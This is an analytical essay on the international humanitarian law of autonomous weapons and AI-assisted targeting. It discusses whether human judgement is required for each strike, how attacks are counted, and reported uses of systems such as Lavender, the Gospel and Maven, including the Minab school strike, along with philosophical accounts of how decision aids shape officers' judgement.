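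The Group of Governmental Experts took a similar position in 2019, when it adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under these principles, states must retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. States should also avoid anthropomorphising these weapons when they draft policy. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes the principles as ambiguous and non-binding. A "decision on the use" of a weapon might mean the decision to launch it or the decision to strike a particular object, so states with opposed positions could accept the same words.

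The advice against anthropomorphising applies to both sides of the debate. Critics who object that a machine "decides who dies" treat it as a decision-maker, and so do supporters who predict that it will "comply" with IHL better than a soldier. A machine without duties cannot comply with them or breach them, so the legal question is whether its users were entitled to carry out the strikes it produces.

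Even if the law binds people, its wording alone does not require a person to judge every attack. A rule about what people must do when they decide on an attack does not require a person to decide on each one, just as a rule that drivers must wear seat belts does not require every car to have a driver. But if nobody decided on an attack, nobody would have to verify the target or weigh the harm. A treaty written to protect civilians can hardly be read to let an armed force escape these duties by removing the people who have them. At a minimum, then, some person must bear the duties of Article 57 for every attack. It is harder to say whether that person must consider the particular target or may decide in advance for a whole class of targets.

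### Arguments for a human judgement about each attack

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that IHL already implicitly requires human judgement, because distinction, proportionality and military necessity all presuppose it. Shany and Shereshevsky quote his claim that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes". The claim concerns what a legal judgement is, so better software would not refute it. Even if a program could predict jury verdicts almost perfectly, a defendant it convicted would not have had a trial, because a trial consists of people hearing the evidence and reaching a conclusion they can give reasons for.

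One difficulty for Asaro's argument is that killing in war does not resemble a conviction. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier without any finding about what that person has done, and may destroy a radar without considering anyone's guilt. The argument fits better where the law requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a man carrying a sack towards a checkpoint is taking a direct part in hostilities. It also fits proportionality, which requires comparing unlike things. The argument therefore supports human judgement for some attacks but not all.

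Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 book chapter by drawing on administrative law. Officials who have discretion generally have a duty to exercise it. If a statute lets an official grant hardship payments, the official may not decide in advance to refuse every application from one district, because applicants are entitled to have someone consider their case. Lieblich and Benvenisti regard an armed force as having a similar public power over the people it may kill. On this view, the force improperly gives up its discretion if it uses a program that settles the outcome before anyone has encountered those people.

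This argument could apply even to a weapon that never misidentifies anyone. However, it is hard to reconcile with the many ways in which armed forces already limit their discretion. A standing order never to fire within 200 metres of a hospital also settles cases in advance, and nobody would call it unlawful. A defender could answer that only advance decisions to kill are objectionable, but a cruise missile may fly for two hours after someone has made such a decision. It differs from a searching weapon because someone considered the object it will hit. The strongest version of the argument therefore concerns attention to a particular target and has little to do with the time before impact.

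### The freedom not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky assume that autonomous weapons could meet the standards of distinction, proportionality and precautions at least as well as soldiers do, and they accept that no rule of IHL explicitly requires human control. Their argument starts from the undisputed point that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.

Shany and Shereshevsky stress that soldiers and their superiors can always hold back from a lawful attack, out of pity or on a whim. They illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War that the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known among writers on the ethics of war. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but did not feel like it. An autonomous weapon would fire if the man matched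 its target profile. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that if such weapons filled the battlefield, every lawful target would always face all the force the law permits.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. But choice has the same weakness. Marco Sassòli, an IHL scholar who has defended the potential advantages of autonomous weapons, has pointed out that only humans can deliberately disobey the rules they have learned. The freedom that let Orwell hold his fire also lets other soldiers shoot prisoners. Shany and Shereshevsky would reply that choice matters for human dignity apart from its results, because both attacker and target can believe that the outcome is still open. This is a moral claim about how people should relate to each other in war, and someone who cares mainly about the number of dead may reject it.

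A permission does not have to be used case by case. A shop with a licence to open on Sundays can decide once to open every Sunday. Similarly, a commander who launches a searching weapon has chosen to use force and could have chosen otherwise. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it is not obvious what morally distinguishes a soldier's decision on the battlefield from that of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon. They answer that launching the weapon removes the last opportunity to change course. Yet gunners who fire at coordinates twenty kilometres away never see an enemy whose vulnerability might move them to mercy. They can refuse to fire, but nothing they see gives them a reason to. If the formal power to refuse is enough, it will save few lives in such cases, while requiring a real occasion for mercy would rule out much of the long-range warfare that IHL has accepted for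 a century.

Engineers could also build restraint into a weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that sometimes spared lawful targets would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. Armed forces may well program a weapon to hold its fire when a target's status is uncertain, but this would protect people who might be civilians, and Orwell's runner was certainly an enemy soldier. To spare him, a programmer would have had to decide in advance which enemy soldiers deserved sparing, and would probably not have anticipated one who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

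The argument mostly does not apply to decision-support systems. An officer who accepts a recommendation can still decline to strike, and Shany and Shereshevsky require only this formal ability to choose. They compare the officer to soldiers under heavy pressure from superiors or comrades, whom the law still treats as free enough to be responsible for their actions. The officer with a minute per building meets this standard but may still violate Article 57, which requires doing everything feasible to verify a target. The lawfulness of decision support depends mostly on accuracy and verification, which Shany and Shereshevsky leave outside their argument.

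Shany and Shereshevsky then consider how the value of choice could become a legal duty. Within IHL, they suggest reading it into the principle of humanity, perhaps through the Martens clause. In 2009 the ICRC relied on humanity and military necessity in a similar way to argue that forces should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets, but leading states and commentators largely rejected the idea. Shany and Shereshevsky consider their own case stronger because everyone accepts that IHL permits attacks without requiring them, but that agreement does not extend to the duty they propose. They also warn that letting humanitarian lawyers derive new duties from humanity would also let military lawyers derive new freedoms from necessity, such as a right to attack an armed group's financial assets.

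Human rights law gives them somewhat more support. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, wrote in General Comment 36 that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life. It held that states should not put them into operation unless their use conforms with that right. Shany and Shereshevsky propose that human rights law should govern dignity because IHL does not address it, much as some scholars already argue that it should govern privacy. But the Committee did not answer the questions it raised, and states have hardly ever applied human rights law to battlefield targeting.

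Shany and Shereshevsky therefore prefer a new treaty rule to a reinterpretation of the old ones. They would also let other considerations override the requirement if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering. States that want to use the weapons would still bear a heavy burden of proof, which they could try to meet in their weapons reviews. This is a reasonable policy, but it does not show that IHL already requires a person to judge each strike.

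### Judgement before launch

Those who reject an implicit requirement usually accept that the rules of attack call for human judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, agree that proportionality and precautions involve subjective decisions, which they did not expect machines to make in the foreseeable future. They argue that people can make these decisions in advance. Programmers make some when they set the level of doubt or expected civilian harm at which the weapon must hold its fire, and the commander makes the decisive one by ordering the weapon into a particular battle.

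The commander must know the weapon's range and blast radius, and also what values the programmers built into it, to judge whether it will perform lawfully in the place where it will be used. If the settings suit a tank battle in open country but the enemy has withdrawn into a village, the commander must change them or not use the weapon.

Schmitt and Thurnher also think that Article 57 applies in full. If a surveillance drone could first narrow down the enemy's location, and the commander can spare one, the commander may not use the autonomous weapon without it. If a remotely controlled weapon could achieve the same result with less civilian harm and no significant loss of safety or effectiveness, the commander must use it instead. They consider time especially important. The longer it has been since a person could last adjust the weapon's settings, the less reasonable the decision to use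 it generally becomes, because people's movements change and the settings may be out of date.

This account demands a lot of the commander. Its main weakness is that it divides the judgement between the programmer, who chooses the values but may not be planning any attack, and the commander, who plans the attack but may not understand those values. Article 57 treats these two people differently. Schmitt and Thurnher make the commander responsible for understanding the values. That is realistic for an instruction such as "do not fire if more than two people are within 50 metres", which any officer can understand, but less so for an image classifier whose developers cannot fully explain its errors. The commander would then have to rely on tests in similar conditions, and without them would have no basis for a lawful decision.

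Shany and Shereshevsky count Sassòli among several scholars who think that autonomous weapons could be lawful, or even obligatory, without human control over each strike, provided that there is a framework of accountability and the results are at least as good as those of soldiers. Another of these scholars, Eric Talbot Jensen, calls the supposed requirement of human judgement "erroneous" in the title of an article that documents how far states disagree about it. Such deep disagreement makes it hard to claim that customary law already requires human judgement about each strike.

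In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues from the structure of the rules that distinction governs how people use weapons, and that a rifle or bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. A commander must therefore know what an autonomous weapon does reliably, what it does badly and which protected people or objects it might strike in the place in question, but need not show that the weapon "satisfies distinction" in general.

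Wood tests this with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. He assumes its destruction would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise uniforms reliably but might mistake a cleaner's mop for a rifle, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Many people would feel the drone breaches the rule of distinction, because it would aim at the cleaner, whom the bomb would kill incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre and that the drone is not an agent with aims of its own. Since the drone should kill fewer civilians, he concludes the attacker would normally have to use it.

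His conclusion about the choice of weapon is persuasive, because an interpretation of distinction that required the attacker to kill ten civilians instead of four would be hard to defend. But his reply depends on treating the whole operation as one attack on one building. If every shot were a separate attack, the attacker would have knowingly arranged several attacks on civilians.

Wood also relies on the rule that people are judged by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench can see that an enemy is unconscious and must spare him. The pilot of a fast aircraft firing at the same trench usually cannot see this, but IHL does not therefore forbid the attack. This is good evidence that the law does not always require the decision to be made by the person best placed to judge the target. The rule could also reward commanders for keeping their distance, since they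 would be responsible for less if they knew less. Article 57 limits this by requiring them to seek the information they can feasibly obtain. Wood also thinks that, because IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, autonomous weapons must arguably be able to recognise when someone is out of the fight, or commanders must use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as for single strikes.

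### One launch, several strikes

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the adversary counts as an attack, even a defensive one, but the article does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. That omission rarely mattered when a person fired each shot, but it matters for weapons that act after a delay or strike more than once.

Suppose a munition circles over 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes. It carries four small warheads and may release one at any radar whose signal matches an enemy air-defence radar. The commander expects to find four such radars, three probably in open fields and one probably beside a farmhouse where ten people are sheltering. Is the "attack" the launch or each strike?

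If the launch is the attack, there is only one attack, and the commander judges it once. Wood supports this reading. He argues that only agents can carry out acts of violence, so everything after deployment is the execution of a process, like the flight of an artillery shell. Wood notes that missiles of this kind may home in on civilian radars, so the commander must know before launch what else in the area emits a similar signal. The commander must also estimate how many people are near the radars and how much could change in half an hour. To assess proportionality, the commander then compares all the expected civilian harm with the advantage of destroying all four radars. Ten deaths might not be excessive if destroying the radars would open a route for the air force. Britain and other states have declared that the relevant advantage is that of the attack as a whole.

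If each strike is an attack, the commander must compare ten deaths with the destruction of one radar, and the deaths may well be excessive. Every strike the munition could make would have to be lawful, though a person would not have to approve each one as it happens. This requirement comes close to the ICRC's demand that commanders assess all possible strikes before activation. Before launching the munition, the commander would have to know where the farmhouse is and exclude it from the search area, or have good evidence that the munition does not strike near buildings.

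The two readings often lead to the same result. A commander who knows where the farmhouse is, and can exclude it without losing much, must do so under both as a feasible precaution. The readings differ when the commander knows that one of the radars is beside a house but not which radar. If the launch is the attack, the commander can weigh the total expected civilian harm against the total expected military advantage, but if each strike is an attack, the commander cannot order a launch that might include a strike causing excessive harm.

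But counting each strike separately is not always better for civilians. If a larger weapon made forty strikes and killed one civilian in each, every death might be proportionate to the value of its target, and nobody would have to ask whether forty deaths were too many. Counting separately can also be unfair to the attacker, because destroying one of four radars may bring little advantage until the other three are gone.

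Wood's argument about agency shows that a munition attacks nobody, but it does not settle how to count attacks, because a person can carry out several with one decision. A saboteur who sets timers on bombs in three buildings and goes home has attacked three buildings, even though the bombs only execute a process. States seem to have recognised this for bombardment in Article 51, which prohibits treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A commander therefore could not treat radars on four distant rooftops as one target by issuing a single launch order.

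The 1987 *Commentary on the Additional Protocols* reports a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a landmine directly endangers a person, which may be months after anyone made a decision. If that is right, IHL has long accepted attacks without a human judgement about the particular victim, which counts against the view that the existing rules require one. But landmines are a poor precedent for relaxed rules on autonomous weapons, since many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines because of the civilians they killed.

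Another difficulty is that attacks must be directed at a specific military objective. Wood's command centre is a specific objective, but "any matching radar in this area" is only a description, and there may be no radar in the area when the munition is launched. If the launch is the attack, the commander should at least have good reason to believe that a radar is there. If each strike is an attack, the munition's sensors identify a specific object later, but the only person involved has chosen it by description. The smaller the area and the better the intelligence, the closer choosing by description comes to choosing an actual radar.

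The commander's duties continue after launch on both readings. If the munition has a data link and a report arrives in the twelfth minute that a bus full of evacuees has stopped beside one of the radars, the commander must suspend the attack. If it has no link, nobody has the practical possibility of stopping it, and on the British view the duty to suspend binds nobody. The commander must then answer for choosing a munition without a link if a suitable one with a link was available. A 2012 US directive, which Schmitt and Thurnher describe, addresses part of this problem by requiring that autonomous weapons be designed to complete their engagements within a period consistent with the commander's intentions or, failing that, to stop or seek further human input.

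How attacks are counted matters less for verification. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify "the objectives to be attacked". The plural means that a single attack can have several objectives, and the duty applies to each of them. An officer who receives a ranked list of twenty buildings and approves it with one signature must therefore do everything feasible to verify every building, whether this is one attack or twenty.

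## How a target is selected with the help of AI

By the time an officer has to verify twenty buildings, other people have already decided what to watch and what to record about each one, and software has often sorted the results. Armed forces call this sequence of steps the targeting cycle or the "kill chain". Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) stress in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that people at several levels of command take part in it. The names and order of the steps vary between armed forces, which may carry out several at once in urgent cases.

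### From raw data to a proposed target

When an army suspects that its enemy is assembling rockets in a town, commanders start with a question, such as where the rockets come from, and turn it into orders for drones, satellites, listening posts and informants. These produce raw data such as hours of video, intercepted calls and lists of phones that connected to a particular mast. Software schedules the sensors and stores what they record, while people still decide which streets to watch and whose phones to follow. Their choices affect the later stages, because a district that drones watch all day will yield more suspicious sightings than one that nobody watches. In Gaza, according to an article published by the Lieber Institute, Israeli forces reportedly used facial recognition at checkpoints to collect biometric data from Palestinians without their knowledge or consent.

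Analysts then have to find the few useful seconds in the recordings. A program trained on labelled images can mark the objects in a video and give each a label and a score, for example "lorry, 0.83". An analyst confirms or rejects these marks. The analyst could also check the footage in which the program marked nothing, but armed forces buy such programs so that people do not have to watch all the footage.

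A lorry seen outside a workshop means little by itself. The next step is to combine the sighting with other sources, such as a phone that once belonged to a rocket engineer and an old database entry for the same address. This produces a single record that describes the building as a suspected rocket workshop. Software matches the sources by place, time, name or number far faster than a person could. People still have to resolve contradictions between the sources, but they can do so only if they know about them. If the workshop has become a bakery since the database entry was made, the record may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

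Someone then nominates the workshop as a target, based on its record and the commander's objectives. The nomination adds it to a list with a priority and often a suggested weapon. Staff used to write a file for each proposal, which limited how many they could make. Software can now score thousands of records against those objectives and rank them. People choose the objectives, and an engineer or analyst chooses how much weight the program gives to a phone call or a parked lorry.

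### From a proposed target to a strike

At the checking stage, an analyst should question the record. The analyst compares the file with fresh evidence and either validates or rejects the target. Software can help by comparing old and new satellite images and highlighting changes such as a new wall or playground. The analyst has to judge whether the building is still a military objective and whether the sources are independent. Two reports based on the same intercepted call, for example, do not corroborate each other.

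The staff also estimate civilian harm. They need to know how the building is constructed, what each available weapon would do to it, and who is likely to be inside or nearby at a given hour. They then produce an expected number of casualties and perhaps some less harmful options, such as a smaller warhead or a strike at night. Software models the explosion fairly well, but the number of people in the building is much harder to estimate, and a person has to decide which assumption to enter.

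A military lawyer receives the file and the estimate, and advises the commander on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Programs can search the rules and compare the coordinates with lists of protected sites. But the lawyer mostly works from facts that others have supplied, so if the file mistakes a bakery for a rocket workshop, even careful advice will not help the people inside.

The commander, or another officer with the authority to attack, then sees a summary in which software may have arranged the options. The officer approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. If the strike is approved, a crew enters the coordinates and launches the weapon. Guidance software steers the weapon, and the crew can stop it only if they have a way to do so and learn of a reason to.

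After the strike, analysts examine new images to judge whether it destroyed the building, whether it harmed civilians and whether another strike is needed. Programs can measure the damage by comparing these images with earlier ones. But the rubble does not show whether anyone made rockets there. If the army records the strike as a success because the building collapsed, the next analyst may take that record as confirmation that the building was a workshop, and engineers may use the record to train the next version of the program.

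### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public allegations about this process concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the Lieber Institute, Lavender reportedly generated at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources.

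In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. The sources also claimed that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and had not required them to examine the raw intelligence behind the lists.

If these figures are right, checking all 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Spending an hour on each name would take eighteen people a year, which a large intelligence service could manage. Nobody has claimed that the army attacked everyone on the list. But much of the time saved would come from checking less, since software could already propose names in almost no time.

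The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, rather than people, as targets. The Conversation relays an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". In November 2023, the Israeli military described it on its own website as a way to produce recommendations for its analysts quickly. The stated aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Such a match could mean that the software had become as good as a careful analyst, or that the analyst had stopped disagreeing with it.

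A third reported system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home, often to their families. The system affects the time and place of an attack more than the choice of target. Even if a marked man is a lawful target, a strike on his home at night endangers relatives who would not be with him if the army attacked him on the road.

Abraham also reported how the army estimated the number of people in a house. A program took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half were thought to have left, a house where ten people had lived would be counted as holding five. Such an estimate might be accurate on average across a district but badly wrong for a single house, because families who stay often take in relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital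 tools used in Gaza, including one that tracked evacuation through mobile phones, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. In the full statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the military described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

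The unnamed officers also described a person approving each strike, so the reply that people decide does not contradict them. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts examined targets independently, which outsiders can neither confirm nor refute. Directives show only what analysts were required to do, and a few officers can describe only what they saw in their own units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly notes that nobody can fully test the claims unless Israel opens its systems to inspection, but it reads the evidence as suggesting that Israel used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

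### Ukraine

Armed forces on both sides of the war in Ukraine have used AI, mostly in drones. Ukrainian forces use a system called Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. In an interview with the Asser Institute (2025), Klonowska said that they also use AIP, a platform from the American software company Palantir. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp had a commercial interest in making this claim, which could refer to anything from drawing the map to choosing the target.

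Jamming makes the Ukrainian case legally important. Klonowska notes that some human-operated tools can switch to an autonomous mode if the enemy jams their communications. An operator might choose a vehicle on a screen, guide a drone towards it, lose the signal 500 metres short, and leave the software to finish the attack. The operator would then be in the same position as a commander whose munition has no data link. Livingstone (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The developer saw a danger familiar from such semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike that did not involve a drone.

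### Maven, from Barisha to Minab

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, the American system behind that debate, in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which is used in most of the steps before a strike is approved. Besides detection, the system combines intelligence, compares the available weapons and presents a commander with options for a strike.

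*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early case that the journalist Katrina Manson revealed. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

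The detection seems to have been correct, since there was a vehicle, but the commander still had to work out during a raid what it was doing there. Shabibi reports that the United States keeps secret how many strikes Maven has assisted. His analysis of Somalia found more civilian harm after American forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and no evidence that the software had reduced harm. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because other aspects of the campaign may also have changed.

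The benefits to the military are easier to document. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) cites a case study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that an Army corps using AI had matched the most efficient artillery targeting in recent American history with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. The study measured efficiency, and a staff of that size has far fewer people who might notice that a file is out of date.

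On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 after a month. Staff can prepare targets for years and many teams can work at once, so this pace does not by itself show that anyone rushed. But checking each of 1,000 targets for two hours would take 200 people a ten-hour day, and the staff had other work.

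Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using a variety of AI tools. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports him saying that these tools did in seconds what used to take days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. By then the campaign had produced the best-documented failure of an AI-assisted targeting process.

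On the first day, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Other counts go as high as 175. The article's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from unnamed officials who took part in the investigation. The Pentagon has not released the report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

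The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, unless they had a poorer image or did not recognise what it showed.

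Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and the software recommended it for the first day. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some personnel at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The staff and the company could therefore each regard checking the intelligence as someone else's job.

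Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for safer ways to attack it, but nobody from one reviewed the site. A review might have caught the mistake, though the officials could not say whether it would have saved the school.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly separates the claim that software was part of the process from the claim that it independently decided to attack. Such an error can also happen without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after American intelligence officers misidentified the building and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A defender of the instrumental view could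 say that Minab was the same mistake with newer equipment. That is probably right about the data, but the checking was different, because nobody in 1999 could have skipped it in the belief that a program was doing it.

UN investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They could apply the Article 57 duty to verify targets without determining what the software did. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

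American officials disagree about how far AI's role should grow. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people must first be confident it would direct violence only where they intended. An unnamed Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the aim was to help troops find targets faster and so strike them faster. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought the systems in Iran had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

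### What the dashboard leaves out

Most users of these systems see only a dashboard, a screen that gathers the results in one place. For the workshop in the earlier example, it might show a red symbol on a map, the words "rocket workshop", a score of 0.91, a photograph and a recommended bomb. The dashboard is designed to let an officer take this in within seconds.

The same screen may not show that the photograph is four years old, or that the 0.91 score refers to the lorry outside, not the building. It may omit a colleague's doubt because the colleague recorded it elsewhere, as happened with the analyst's remarks on Minab. It is unlikely to show the forty buildings that fell just below the threshold, or that an engineer recently lowered that threshold. In the Asser Institute interview, Klonowska says that lawyers may take "confidence" to mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas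 a confidence score is a statistical estimate that does not always reflect how reliable the system is.

Dashboards also spread beyond selecting bombing targets. As commander of American naval forces in the Middle East, Cooper set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in 2021 to bring uncrewed vessels and AI into naval operations. Small craft from several companies monitor the sea, and software flags vessels that behave unusually so that a crew on shore can decide where to send a ship. Calling behavior unusual is already an interpretation. A captain who switches off a boat's transponder may be smuggling weapons or hiding a good fishing ground from competitors. The crew on shore can find out by sending someone to look, an option that officers planning a missile strike often lack.

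Engineers could design a dashboard to show the date on every image, list the sources that disagree and leave unranked any building whose record is more than a year old. After Minab, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. So designers could have shown officers at least part of what they did not see in February. But a warning helps only if an officer has time to read it, and a program cannot flag a contradiction with a note in a database it does not search.

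A single targeting system may depend on many suppliers. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. Google, the first main AI contractor, withdrew after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. Palantir took over the platform, while several defence contractors helped train the detection programs. Anthropic supplied the language model that lets users query Maven in ordinary English. That arrangement broke down because Anthropic wanted to rule out fully automated strikes and the tracking of US citizens. By April 2026, the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements.

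An officer can hardly tell which company's product drew a box on the map or wrote a summary. Replacing the language model might change how the summary describes the same evidence, perhaps turning "possible workshop" into "workshop", without changing anything else on the screen. Former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, which blurs the line between the supplier and the staff. People familiar with the contracts told the newspaper that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from its terms.

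The claim that software is "only a tool" is therefore accurate for the approval step, as far as outsiders can tell. No public evidence shows that software ordered a strike in Gaza or Iran, and in both places an officer could have refused. But an officer needs a reason to refuse a target, and that reason has to come from the earlier steps. Whoever approved the strike on Minab had full authority to reject a school, but the file they had described the target as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility.

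## How decision aids change the judgement of the people who use them

Many philosophers of technology argue, against the instrumental view, that a tool affects what its users notice, which options they consider and sometimes what they want. If so, a decision aid could change an officer's judgement even when all its data are accurate. A defender of the instrumental view might reply that at Minab the tool merely passed on bad data, and that better data would have let the officer who approved the strike judge well.

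### Heidegger on technology as a means

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger stated the instrumental view more clearly than most of its defenders. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he gave the two usual definitions of technology, "a means to an end" and "a human activity". He thought they belong together, since people set ends and make the means to reach them. He accepted that this combined definition is correct, for a jet aircraft as much as for a hand tool, but objected that it encourages people to think only about mastering technology and so to overlook how technology changes the way everything else appears to them.

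Heidegger argued that modern technology makes things appear as stock, ready for someone to order and use. Engineers at a power station on the Rhine see the river as a supply of water pressure. People can appear in the same way, as in the phrase "human resources". If a headquarters keeps a bank of 2,000 approved targets and strikes 100 a day, its staff may report after two weeks that the bank is running low. They would have begun to treat a lack of places to bomb as a shortage, although nobody ordered them to and no manual lists this among the software's functions.

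A card index of targets could produce the same attitude as Maven. Heidegger described modern technology so generally that we cannot use his account to judge whether Maven affects its users more than a card index would. Later philosophers kept his interest in how things appear to people but studied particular devices.

### What a device shows and hides

The American philosopher Don Ihde, in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), distinguished four relations between people and devices. In an embodiment relation, people perceive through a device and hardly notice it, as a soldier does with night-vision goggles. In a hermeneutic relation, they read the device, as when someone indoors learns from a thermometer that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. In an alterity relation, they deal with the device almost as another person, as an officer may when typing questions to a language model.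 In a background relation, the device affects people who pay it no attention, as central heating does. A program that discards uninteresting drone footage overnight affects the analyst who arrives in the morning in the same way.

Ihde argued that devices strengthen some parts of experience while weakening others. Galileo's telescope enlarged the moon but cut it off from the surrounding sky. A thermal camera can reveal a person behind a hedge at night, but it does not show the colour of their clothes. Even when the picture is accurate and the operator makes no mistake, the operator has much better evidence that someone is there than of who they are, and the rule of distinction depends on who they are.

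People who rely on a device can also misread it. Ihde's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators could observe the reactor only through instruments and misread them. An officer who knows a building only from a dashboard is in a similar position. If the symbol on the map is wrong, the rest of the screen may not reveal the error.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended the idea, usually called technological mediation, to moral choices. One of his main examples, in *Moralizing Technology* (2011), is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the foetus as a patient whose health doctors can measure, and it makes the expectant parents responsible for deciding what to do about the result. Even refusing the scan has become a decision. The parents still decide for themselves, but they face these decisions only because the scan exists.

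A ranked target list can change which choice an officer feels obliged to justify. If nobody has ever proposed a particular bakery as a target, the officer has no decision to make about it. Once it is listed as a suspected rocket workshop, leaving it alone becomes a decision, which the officer may have to defend if rockets later come from that street. The officer may then look for a reason to refuse the strike, although the law still requires a reason to approve it.

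Verbeek thought people could design devices with these effects in mind and learn to use them critically. In *AI as a Political Artefact*, Slavina (2025) applies Ihde's relations to decision-support systems and identifies where designers exert this influence, including in the choice of data, thresholds, default settings and the interface. She borrows Lucas Introna's example of a cash machine, which is designed for customers who can see the screen and remember a code. Similarly, a targeting screen that accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection is designed for an officer who normally approves.

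Slavina adds that two organisations can use the same system differently. For example, a military command may value speed, while a diplomatic agency may value the chance to contest a result. The system therefore makes some conduct easier but does not determine what an organisation does with it.

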